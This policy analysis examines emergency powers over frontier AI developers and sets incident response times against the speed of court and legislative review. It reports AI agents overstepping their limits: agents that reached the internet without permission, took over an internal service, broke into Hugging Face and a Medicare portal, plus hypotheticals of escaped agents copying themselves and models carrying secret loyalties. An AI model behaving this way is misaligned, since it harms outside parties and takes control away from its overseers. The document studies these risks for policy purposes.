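Someone who fears misalignment also has practical reasons to distrust the state, because a government that seizes a developer may not intend to stop its work. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from March 2025, weighs two effects of government control over human-level AI without deciding which is larger. Fewer groups would have dangerous systems, so there would be fewer chances for a fatal mistake. But competition between companies could become a race between hostile states, and each might deploy its systems before making them safe. If officials took over a laboratory after an accident and restarted training in secret to stay ahead of China, the seizure would have increased the risk that justified it. Someone with this worry could support quick suspensions and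 still want seizure to require a court's approval or be banned outright.

Someone who mainly fears concentrated power may in turn want officials to move fast against a developer. Suppose an employee reports that the chief executive has had a secret loyalty built into a model the army is about to install. A hearing before any order would warn the company and give it time to delete the training records that prove the plot. An immediate suspension, with a duty like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act to preserve the weights and records, would protect the evidence and keep the army from installing the model.

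The bills were not written for this case. The Kill Switch Act might cover it, because one of its triggers is a system pursuing a goal that its operator, here the army, did not intend. The FRONTIER Act might count the model as evading its user's control, but the Secretary of Commerce would also have to foresee casualties or property damage above the bill's thresholds, and a bloodless coup might cause neither.

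Neither bill would help if the president were planning the coup, since both give the power to members of the president's cabinet. A fast emergency power can protect the public from a company, but protecting the public from the executive requires limits on that power and courts and legislators who can enforce them. Someone worried about coups has a reason to treat suspension and seizure differently, because a suspended model is unavailable to the president as well as the company.

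Davidson thinks the two concerns conflict mainly over whether to merge AI development into one project. A single project might be easier to keep safe from accidents and theft, but it would leave one group in control of the most capable models. Davidson prefers several regulated projects. Two developers that train their models separately could test each other's models for secret loyalties, and the army could let one company's system shut down a robot that the other company's system controls. Repeated seizures would tend to remove this protection by putting the leading models under one authority, even if officials had a good reason each time.

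Most other precautions help against both dangers. Audits for hidden goals can reveal a secret loyalty or a goal that arose by accident. Monitoring how a developer uses its computers can expose an escaped agent or an executive's private project, and strong security makes it harder for an insider to tamper with training. None of these measures requires an emergency order, but 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that leaders seeking power may remove them when they become inconvenient.

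## How fast AI emergencies move and how long review takes

The harm from delay, L, depends on how fast a danger grows while officials wait for a judge or a vote. Two incidents in 2026, both involving OpenAI's agents, left records detailed enough to show when the delays occurred. In both, most of the time passed before anyone who could act knew what was happening, and no court or legislature delayed the response.

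### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI is usually said to have taken four days to trace the July intrusion to its own agents, counting from July 16, when Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes warnings that began much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the company's research network. Responders linked it to an ongoing test of hacking ability, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, after an internal service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, and the tests resumed on July 7.

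The next day, agents reached the public internet again. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A separate alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On July 20, the two companies compared findings and realized they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests around then and told the public about the incident on July 21.

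OpenAI identified its agents seven days after the intrusion ended, 12 days after they reached the internet in July, and 23 days after the June alert. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI knew about it.

An emergency order could have done little during the intrusion, because nobody knew which company to send it to. If officials had applied to a court on July 20, a court that took five days would have ruled on July 25. OpenAI reported that most of the models concerned were shut down by July 23, and on July 25 it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It found and shut down one more version on July 29. Waiting for the court would have mattered only if OpenAI had refused to act.

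If OpenAI had reported the June 27 alert to the government within a day, officials would have had ten days before the agents reached the internet in July. That is enough time for a quick court hearing, but it would have helped only if officials had recognized a danger that OpenAI's own responders had judged tolerable. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the leaders handling incidents did not grasp in early July how significant the agents' communication with each other was. A government office that received many such alerts might well have let this one pass too.

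In June, the test continued because nobody stopped it. Since then, CyberScoop reports, OpenAI has changed its process so that monitoring will alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and the work will pause automatically if they don't resolve it.

### The Medicare breach

The other incident took much longer to reach the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

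OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. The email went to a public tip-off address, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the report after a weekend and confirmed on September 15 that the portal had a flaw. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

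Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The complaint is fair about the four weeks OpenAI took to send its email after recording the breach. But up to 54 days had passed before OpenAI recorded it, and the news then took nine more days to travel through the government. A faster emergency power would not have shortened any of these steps.

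Reporting deadlines could shorten the delay between a developer recording an incident and telling the government. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's new law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, starting when OpenAI recorded it, Services Australia would have had the email by August 15, which is 26 days sooner but still eight weeks after the breach.

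Relying on voluntary disclosure looks unwise after a third case. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. All three cases come from one developer, though, and other companies may disclose incidents faster or slower.

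### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study covers far more cases. It records whether something stopped a harmful AI system, but not how long that took. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses, contained 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

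The roughly 80% without any stop come to 972 incidents. Sometimes the harm was over before anyone could react, as when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck in 2016 and killed its driver. Perez does not count it as a stop if a company withdraws a product after the harm is complete. The other 241 incidents did have a stop:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
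| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or hosting provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked in real time | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

Many of the 506 incidents involve deepfakes, false statements or biased decisions, which an emergency order against a frontier developer would not address, so the figure is weaker support for a new emergency power than it appears. Perez's rules also class harmful AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap by convention, even though reliably screening such content in advance is not technically feasible. Giving that obstacle more weight would reclassify many cases as technical gaps.

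Technology was the missing element in 51 of 64 cases for physical harms and in 30 of 35 for agents. Of those 30 agents, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots, and only six were software agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. The study therefore provides very little evidence about software agents.

The coding has other weaknesses. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on what could have stopped it in only about 60%. Perez has no agreement rate for the split between legal and technical gaps. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, five needed correcting. The database also contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a harm that somebody quietly prevented.

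More important for the dispute over safeguards, the study has no category for orders that came too late because officials were waiting for approval, so it cannot show how often that happens. It does show that many systems keep running for reasons other than a wait for approval.

### Who has to act when control is lost

Research on preparing for loss of control covers who should act in more detail than how many hours they would have. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial ones.

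An accidental incident might involve many AI agents interacting too quickly for anyone to supervise them. Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers for such incidents, like those that halt stock trading, and thinks companies and governments could install them now with fairly little political difficulty. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control. Officials would escalate step by step, from isolating the system to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. They would need to prepare an authorization process in advance, comparable to those for national security decisions.

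Court review matters mainly for this escalation, since a circuit breaker trips before anyone could ask a judge. Time limits could also cause trouble. Gruetzemacher points out that a contained AI system might leave dormant copies on other devices, so lifting the restrictions too soon would bring the danger back. An order that lapses after a few weeks would need a renewal process that works while investigators are still searching for copies.

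Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detecting or verifying an incident, although those steps took most of the time in both OpenAI incidents. The paper also summarizes two RAND reports from 2025. One emphasizes organizational readiness and coordination between the many parties involved, and the other emphasizes the institutions a government needs before it can respond. The Medicare email that sat unread is a small example of what can go wrong without those institutions.

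Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, classify loss of control over AI by its severity and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. They recommend testing before deployment, continuous monitoring, and emergency plans that officials can easily put into effect.

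They also warn that without an agreed definition, officials may raise false alarms or miss early signs. A Senate bill that Stix and colleagues quote counts any system that operates beyond its intended scope as a loss of control, which would cover the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion. The definition Gruetzemacher uses requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so it probably would not cover them. Officials using the Senate definition might have treated the June alert as an emergency, while those using Gruetzemacher's would have had no reason to act even in July.

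### Response times and review times compared

The table compares how fast the incidents moved with how long some actual reviews took. Each review time comes from a single case. Most of these cases were famous, and judges or legislators hurried them, so ordinary reviews would probably take longer.

| Type | From start to finish | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Fable 5: Amazon's warning to the worldwide withdrawal | About 1 day |
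| Incident | Hugging Face: agents reach the internet in July to OpenAI identifying them | 12 days |
| Incident | Hugging Face: June alert to OpenAI identifying its agents | 23 days |
| Incident | Medicare: breach to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days |
| Incident | Medicare: OpenAI's record to its email | At least 29 days |
| Incident | Medicare: email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |
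| Emergency court order | Police request to a judge's emailed warrant, in the fastest US cases | Under 15 minutes |
| Emergency court order | President Trump's 2017 travel ban to the first ruling against part of it | About 1 day |
| Emergency court order | Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon to the injunction | 17 days |
| Appeals | Pentagon Papers: the government's lawsuit to the Supreme Court's decision | 15 days |
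| Appeals | Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case: filing to the refusal to suspend the label | 30 days |
| Appeals | Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case: filing to the decision | 200 days |
| Agency review | 737 MAX: second crash to the US grounding | 3 days |
| Agency review | Medicare: OpenAI's email to confirmation of the flaw | 5 days |
| Legislative vote | South Korea, 2024: martial law to the vote against it | Under 3 hours |
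| Legislative vote | September 11 attacks to Congress authorizing force | 3 days |

Courts and legislatures can act within hours or days when they treat a matter as urgent, but they can also be very slow. The litigation over the emergency tariffs took about ten months to reach a Supreme Court decision, and Perez describes a dispute lasting more than five years over whether LinkedIn could block a company from copying its pages.

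The fastest reviews usually involved a question answerable from a few documents or from common knowledge. A judge asked to approve an AI order may have to decide whether a jailbreak makes a model much more dangerous, which is harder to do from a short written statement. Services Australia took five days to confirm a flaw in its own portal, and that may be a more realistic guide, although an unread email and a weekend accounted for most of the delay.

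### When safeguards cause the delay

Some dangers would move faster than any government order. An agent might copy itself onto outside servers within minutes, and a judge who ruled within 15 minutes of being asked would still be too late if nobody had noticed the agent for a week. The delay in such a case comes from late detection and the lack of a technical means to stop copies that have already spread. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that datacenter controls were technically ready to use, but that controls built into AI chips and restrictions on consumer computers had no working prototypes.

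This weakens the example of the escaped agents that spread to a dozen countries while a judge read the evidence. The example depends on the developer reporting the escape the same evening, and on an order that evening containing it. In the Hugging Face incident, the developer did not know for 12 days. Removing the judge helps only when the warning comes early and an order can still work. Such an emergency is possible and could be very serious, but neither of the 2026 incidents was one. The best protection against the fastest dangers is an automatic pause, along with staff at the developer who can stop a system without asking their managers.

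Safeguards are most likely to be the main cause of delay when a danger develops over days or weeks and officials already know about it, know which company to address and have an order that would work. A jailbreak in a public model fits this description. In June, about a day passed between Amazon's warning and the withdrawal of Fable 5. If the Commerce Department had first needed a ruling that took as long as Anthropic's injunction, the model would have stayed online for about 18 days, 17 of them spent waiting for the court. With a one-day hearing, it would have stayed online for about two days.

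The same problem arises if an employee warns officials that a developer will publish the weights of a dangerous model next week, because a 17-day review would end after the release. This is the strongest case for letting officials act immediately, though a one-day hearing would address most of the concern.

Other dangers build over months or years, such as a public service's growing dependence on a system that nobody could safely switch off. A review of two or three weeks adds little to the harm they cause. Action comes late because officials lack expertise, disagree about the evidence or have no legal authority. Perez gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. US courts kept using its scores for years after critics had documented its errors and racial bias, because no institution had the job of suspending it. Expert regulators with the authority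 to act can still misjudge a danger, as US regulators did when they let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash.

A danger can also develop slowly at first and then speed up. The warnings at OpenAI built up from May to July, and the break-in then took three days. If officials can review a problem while it is still developing slowly, they have less need for a power to skip review later.

### How to make review faster

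Evaluations done in advance would give reviewers a baseline, as in Anthropic's framework and Rasser's plan. Zhang and colleagues suggest going further with frontier safety policies, in which developers announce how they will test for dangerous abilities, what result would count as dangerous, and how they would respond. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that a model must not cross. In an emergency, a judge could then ask whether the model had crossed one of its developer's lines. Developers may draw the lines too generously, but an order against a model below all of them would still need a good explanation, which gives some protection against pretext.

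Pre-release evaluations would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Evaluators would also have to examine internal models and check that the testing environment can contain them.

Keeping judges on call can remove most of the wait for a hearing. The court that approves secret surveillance in the United States has a judge on duty each week, and federal judges can approve ordinary search warrants by phone. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a case about blood tests for drunk drivers, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that some judges had returned warrants by email in less than 15 minutes. An AI order would take longer, but a judge with a security clearance, a technical adviser and a recent evaluation of the model could probably decide within a day. Congress could also let the order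 take effect automatically if the judge missed the deadline, as it did for Treasury requests to have a failing financial firm taken over. The government would need its own duty officer too, because the judge can't act until someone has read the developer's warning.

A quick hearing is also less likely to uncover a pretext, especially if the judge hears only the government's side. In the earlier example with invented numbers, prior review prevented 20 units of harm per attempt and caused 16 through delay. If a judge on call cut the harm from delay by four fifths, the net gain would rise from 4 to 16.8, above the 13.2 from later review. But if the hurried judge caught only a quarter of abusive orders instead of half, the gain would fall to 6.8. The judge would have to catch about 41% of them to match later review.

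Congress could require both a quick approval and a fuller hearing soon afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government asked a judge to stop The New York Times from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the judge temporarily did so the same day. The newspaper had to wait fifteen days until the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. Having to ask a court first barely delayed the government.

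With the same invented numbers, suppose the judge on call catches a quarter of abusive orders, and the later hearing catches another quarter after those orders have done 30% of their harm. The gain is 13.8, barely more than from later review alone. So for most suspensions, it may matter little whether a judge on call approves the order first, as long as a proper hearing follows quickly.

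## Whether safeguards stop abuse of emergency powers

The numerical comparison of prior and later review assumed, for illustration, that a full hearing catches half of all abusive orders. The true share matters a great deal, because a safeguard that catches almost none isn't worth even a day's delay. No government has yet used an emergency power over AI often enough for anyone to measure that share. The nearest evidence comes from states of emergency, in which a government takes extra powers over a whole country, and from court cases, votes and renewals that tested particular measures.

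### Democracies under a state of emergency

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. It measured decline using data from V-Dem, a research project that draws on the judgments of more than 3,000 country experts. The increase is relative, so if a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a normal year, its chance in an emergency year would be 3.5%, and most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

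The increase was 59% in an earlier version of the analysis, which the two researchers summarized in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). The data contained only 54 cases of serious decline, so modest changes in method could change the result. Their main example was Turkey. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdogan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups.

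Turkey also shows why the correlation is hard to interpret. The emergency powers may have done the damage, but a coup attempt can damage a democracy by itself, and a leader who already wants more power will welcome the excuse to take it. Lührmann and Rooney controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality, but controls of that kind don't capture a leader's intentions.

Comparing emergencies with different causes helps a little. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) followed 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 and compared each with its own average over time. Emergencies declared over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with worse democratic institutions, those over terrorism with no change, and those over natural disasters mostly with improvement. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* similarly found that in established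 democracies, emergencies over man-made domestic events are associated with decline, while those over natural disasters are not. By contrast, IGCC's *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test* reports that repeated disasters can weaken democracies, mainly through emergency measures that are difficult to reverse. Its sample contained only democracies, whereas Rydén and colleagues included dictatorships, which have more room to improve.

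Most of this evidence suggests that disaster emergencies do less damage than political ones, so the harm probably depends more on the circumstances than on the legal form. An escaped AI agent, like an earthquake, gives officials no particular opponent to act against, but a jailbreak at an outspoken developer could give them one, as a protest does.

### Whether stricter rules are harder to abuse

Constitutions differ a lot in who can declare an emergency and on what grounds. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) collected 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about one in seven, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their own constitutions more often than democratic ones. More surprisingly, governments that needed a second legislative chamber to approve the emergency also broke them more often than governments that didn't.

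A second chamber's approval may still be useful. A strict rule gives governments more ways to break the law, so it can raise the count of unlawful emergencies without causing more abuse. Suppose two presidents each declare an emergency without asking anyone. If only one of their constitutions requires approval, only that president has acted unlawfully.

The same counting problem complicates the results of Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026). *Covid and the Constitution* found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies and in countries with better rule of law. But the risk was also higher where the constitution's emergency provisions were more permissive, which the counting problem can't easily explain, because permissive provisions are harder to break. Among 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues likewise found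 more unlawful ones where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring them. So there is some evidence that broad triggers make abuse more likely, which counts against the FRONTIER Act's loose definition of an imminent risk.

In a separate analysis, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments that can easily declare an emergency do so more often over natural disasters, but no more often over political turmoil. One explanation is that procedural hurdles discourage officials who are unsure whether they need the powers but make little difference to those who badly want them.

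Supporters of wide executive powers could accept some abuse if the powers saved lives. Natural disasters offer a rough test because governments do not create them as a pretext for declaring an emergency. Across up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive wider emergency powers, after adjustment for income, population and the number of people affected. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the difference.

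However, the difference did not depend on whether the government had declared an emergency. Powers that nobody activated are unlikely to have caused deaths, so wide powers on paper may just be more common in countries that handle disasters badly. The data provide no evidence that such powers save lives, but they don't establish that the powers cause deaths. The comparison with AI is also loose, because rescue work depends mostly on crews and equipment, while stopping a model depends on authority over one company.

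Peltz has the most direct evidence in favor of safeguards. In established democracies between 1973 and 2018, abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and opposition parties that could investigate the government. Countries with strong courts usually have other protections too, such as a free press, so the courts may explain only part of the difference.

### How American judges treat a false reason

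In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded 5–4 that this reason was contrived.

Judges normally accept an agency's stated reason and look only at the documents behind the decision. They look further after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", which is hard to make without the documents that would prove it. In this case, a memo the government filed three months after the announcement helped its opponents. In it, Ross said he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The trial judge then ordered the government to complete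 its file. The additional material showed that Ross's staff had tried to get a request from other offices before persuading the Justice Department to make one.

Pretext claims can therefore win, but few challengers will have such strong evidence. The Court distinguished Ross's decision from the typical case, in which an agency has both stated and unstated reasons. If an official has a genuine report of a jailbreak and also dislikes the developer, that is the typical case, and the official's decision would probably survive this test. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action as pretextual. A year earlier, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Court had upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries because the security reason was plausible on its face, despite the president's hostile remarks about Muslims.

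A First Amendment claim like the one Anthropic won in San Francisco against the Pentagon is better suited to cases where the government has mixed motives. Once a company shows that hostility to its speech played a substantial part in the government's decision, the government has to show that it would have acted anyway.

Even a successful challenger may win very little. The Court also held that Ross had the power to ask about citizenship and enough evidence to justify doing so. *The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census* (Schwartz and Hayes, 2019) explained that the department could have tried again with a genuine reason. It ran out of time because the government had said the forms must be final by the end of June, and the Court ruled on June 27. On July 2, the Justice Department announced that the question would not appear. An AI developer would have no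 printing deadline to protect it, so officials could reissue the order with a better explanation.

### What is left to undo when a court rules

The Court ruled before the census began, so Ross's question had not yet harmed anyone. Two other governments lost in court over emergency measures that had already taken effect. The table shows the number of days from each government's action.

| Measure | First ruling against it | Higher court's ruling | What the rulings could still undo |
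|---|---|---|---|
| US census question, March 26, 2018 | 295 days | 458 days | Everything, because the census had not begun |
| First US emergency tariffs, February 1, 2025 | 116 days, but an appeals court paused it | 384 days | Future tariffs, and past ones through refunds |
| Canada's Emergencies Act declaration, February 14, 2022 | 708 days | 1,432 days | Very little, because the emergency had ended after 9 days |

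President Trump's first emergency tariffs had been in force for more than a year when the Supreme Court ruled against them, though the case should have been the easiest to decide quickly. The justices did not have to decide what the president's motives were or whether the emergencies were real. The dispute turned largely on two words in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, "regulate" and "importation", and in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) the Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorize tariffs. By then, the much broader tariffs that Trump announced on April 2, 2025, had lasted over ten months. A trade court had ruled against both sets of tariffs by late May 2025, but the government kept collecting the money while it appealed. The rates also changed far faster than judges could rule. The April tariff on Chinese goods went from 34% to 84% in less than a week, and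 to 125% the next day.

The government can repay importers, because customs records list what each one paid. Repayment doesn't help most shoppers who paid higher prices, or a business that has closed. On the day of the ruling, the president also announced a new worldwide tariff under a different law.

In Canada, truckers and other protesters blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The government declared an emergency, police cleared the streets, and banks froze roughly 280 accounts without a court order. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court held that the declaration was unreasonable and that the measures violated Canadians' constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed in January 2026. The banks had long since released the accounts, so the rulings could do little except support claims for damages.

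Nobody proved a pretext in Canada, and the declaration looks more like a mistaken order than an abusive one. Another judge, Paul Rouleau, led an official inquiry and concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold. Mosley wrote that he might have made the same choice in the ministers' place. Two experienced judges studied a nine-day emergency at length and disagreed, so a judge who reviews an AI order within days will seldom be certain that officials were wrong.

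Courts can act sooner by issuing temporary orders, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic after 17 days. In a short emergency these are the only rulings likely to arrive in time, and the FRONTIER Act would mostly bar them until the Secretary issues a final order. The Canadian courts were at least willing to judge an emergency that had ended. An American court might dismiss such a case as moot unless the challenger could show that the government was likely to do the same thing again.

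### Votes in Seoul and Washington

Legislatures can be much faster. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and a military decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's. Soldiers entered the Assembly building. Some members climbed over fences to get in, and less than three hours after the declaration those present voted 190–0 to end it. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn.

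South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it, and gives the president no veto. When President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, the opposition already held 192 of the 300 seats. If a majority had been loyal to him, the Assembly probably would not have voted to end martial law that night, although 18 members of his own party did join the vote.

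South Korea's constitution also requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law, but this check failed. Yoon held a meeting of about five minutes, and the ministers were badly placed to stop the president who had appointed them. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, since the Secretary must consult an Under Secretary whom the Secretary appoints.

The US Congress once had a power much like the Assembly's. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court held, in an immigration case, that Congress cannot overrule the executive this way. Since 1985 a resolution has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) points out that a declaration still unlocks powers in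 137 statutory provisions, some of which let the president shut down or take over communications facilities.

Both houses first passed such a resolution in 2019, against the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed it, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to let the emergency end a month later. The Act also requires both houses to consider each emergency every six months, which they have mostly not done. In March 2025 the House majority voted not to count the remaining days of the year's session as calendar days for a resolution against the emergency behind the first tariffs, so the deadline for a vote could not arrive.

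The main difference between the two countries is how many votes the president's opponents need. In Seoul, 151 of 300 members were enough, whereas a US president can keep an emergency going with the support of slightly more than a third of one house. Congress could get closer to the Korean result by making an AI order lapse unless both houses vote to continue it, as in Ackerman's plan, because the president could not then use a veto to keep the order in force.

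A legislature's vote to approve an emergency is weak evidence that the danger is real. Canada's House of Commons approved the 2022 emergency declaration by 185 votes to 151 a week after the emergency began, but the courts later held the declaration unlawful.

### Time limits that officials can renew

A time limit protects people much less when the official who issued the order can renew it. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979. Under the National Emergencies Act, it ends each year unless the president renews it, and every president since has renewed it. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes a general "exit problem" in which constitutions specify who can declare an emergency and how, but don't adequately address how it should end.

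Requiring a legislature to approve emergency powers doesn't help much if the government controls the legislature. El Salvador declared an emergency over gang violence in March 2022 and has extended it repeatedly, according to The Recursive. Each extension needs the approval of a legislature that President Nayib Bukele's party dominates. In Hungary, the government began passing emergency measures as if they were ordinary laws in 2015 and had created a permanent state of exception by 2023, according to *How misuse of emergency powers dismantled the rule of law in Hungary*.

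Governments can also avoid the limits on emergency powers by never declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of presidential orders in India that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Similarly, American officials could use export law instead of a dedicated AI power.

The closest American parallel to a 90-day AI order is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run during an emergency. Since 2015, orders that conflict with environmental law have had to expire within 90 days, but the Secretary can renew them for another 90 days as often as the emergency requires.

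The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on May 31, 2025. Eight days earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay available. He renewed the order in August, in November and again in February 2026, extending the total period covered to almost a year. The first order cited summer demand for electricity, and the November one cited winter demand. The Energy Department also kept the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania open, issuing an order one day before two units were due to close. By the end of 2025 it had done the same for plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado.

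The department may well believe these emergencies are real. Data centers are pushing up demand for electricity, and PJM, which runs the grid in Pennsylvania and neighboring states, supported the Eddystone order. But in April 2025, before the department had found an emergency at any of these plants, the president told it to use this power to keep important plants running. It is hard to tell a series of real emergencies from a settled policy of keeping coal plants open, and the 90-day limit does not help distinguish them.

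The limit may even make the orders harder to challenge. Opponents must first ask the department to reconsider, and can go to court only after it refuses or 30 days pass without a response. By the time judges have the written arguments, the disputed order has usually expired and another has replaced it. Meanwhile, the Campbell plant's owner reported net costs of about $80 million by the end of September 2025 and expects to recover them from electricity customers across the region.

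### What this suggests for 90-day AI orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could renew final orders in much the same way. Suppose a provisional order runs for its full 45 days, a final order replaces it, and the developer sues that day. If the court took 171 days to reach a full decision, as in Anthropic's San Francisco case, it would rule on day 216. By then, the first final order would have expired on day 135, and its renewal would have nine days left. A preliminary injunction granted as quickly as Judge Lin's would come on day 62.

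Requiring a new finding on current facts is unlikely to stop a determined official from renewing an order. The Commerce Department could always cite a newer jailbreak or test result, just as the Energy Department can always cite the coming summer or winter. Yet an absolute limit on renewals would be risky if a dangerous model took many months to fix, as the 737 MAX did.

Congress could instead let the Secretary issue the first final order alone but have the order lapse unless a court or an independent board approves each renewal. Officials would have up to 135 days to prepare their evidence, so in a real emergency they could apply early enough to avoid a gap. A judge could still be too deferential, but the government would have to persuade someone it cannot fire, and a developer would not have to start a new lawsuit every three months. Congress could also let one lawsuit cover every later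 renewal of the same order.

### Which safeguards would have stopped an abusive order

The Korean vote and the injunction for Anthropic stopped measures early because people outside the executive could end them without its consent. Making an order lapse without outside approval can give similar protection, at least when the order's supporters don't control whoever gives the approval. None of these safeguards has to delay the first order, so protecting against abuse may not have to make an emergency power slow. But each safeguard allows some harm before it takes effect.

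Full court judgments usually end abuse late. They are most useful when the measure has not yet begun, as with the census, or when money can repair most of the damage. Neither condition fits the case of a suspended AI developer that is losing customers well.

Several other safeguards mainly add paperwork: renewals that need only the issuing official's signature, consultation with that official's subordinates, notices to congressional committees, and resolutions that the president can veto. But paperwork can help in a later court challenge. The challengers in the census case won largely because the government's own documents contradicted its stated reason. Written findings about an AI order could help a developer in the same way, provided that a court can hear the case and order the government to release the rest of the file.

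### Whether late rulings deter the next official

This record may understate how much the courts restrain officials, because it leaves out any measures that officials dropped after a lawyer warned them they would lose. A ruling that comes too late for one company can also protect the next. Since February 2026 no president has been able to base tariffs on the emergency economic powers act, and the law that Trump turned to instead caps tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. Peltz's finding about independent high courts also fits this more hopeful reading.

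Reason's *SCOTUS Ruling on Adding a Citizenship Question to the Census* argued that the Court would almost certainly have approved the question if Ross had been less dishonest. A successor might conclude from this that it is safer either to give the real reason or to keep it out of the files.

The two actions against Anthropic are consistent with either lesson. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures on March 26, and the Commerce Department issued its order 78 days later, so the injunction evidently did not stop the administration from acting against the company again. But the Pentagon's punishment had started with insults on social media, while the June order was a formal letter that cited particular legal provisions. Officials may have had a better reason the second time or just better legal advice.

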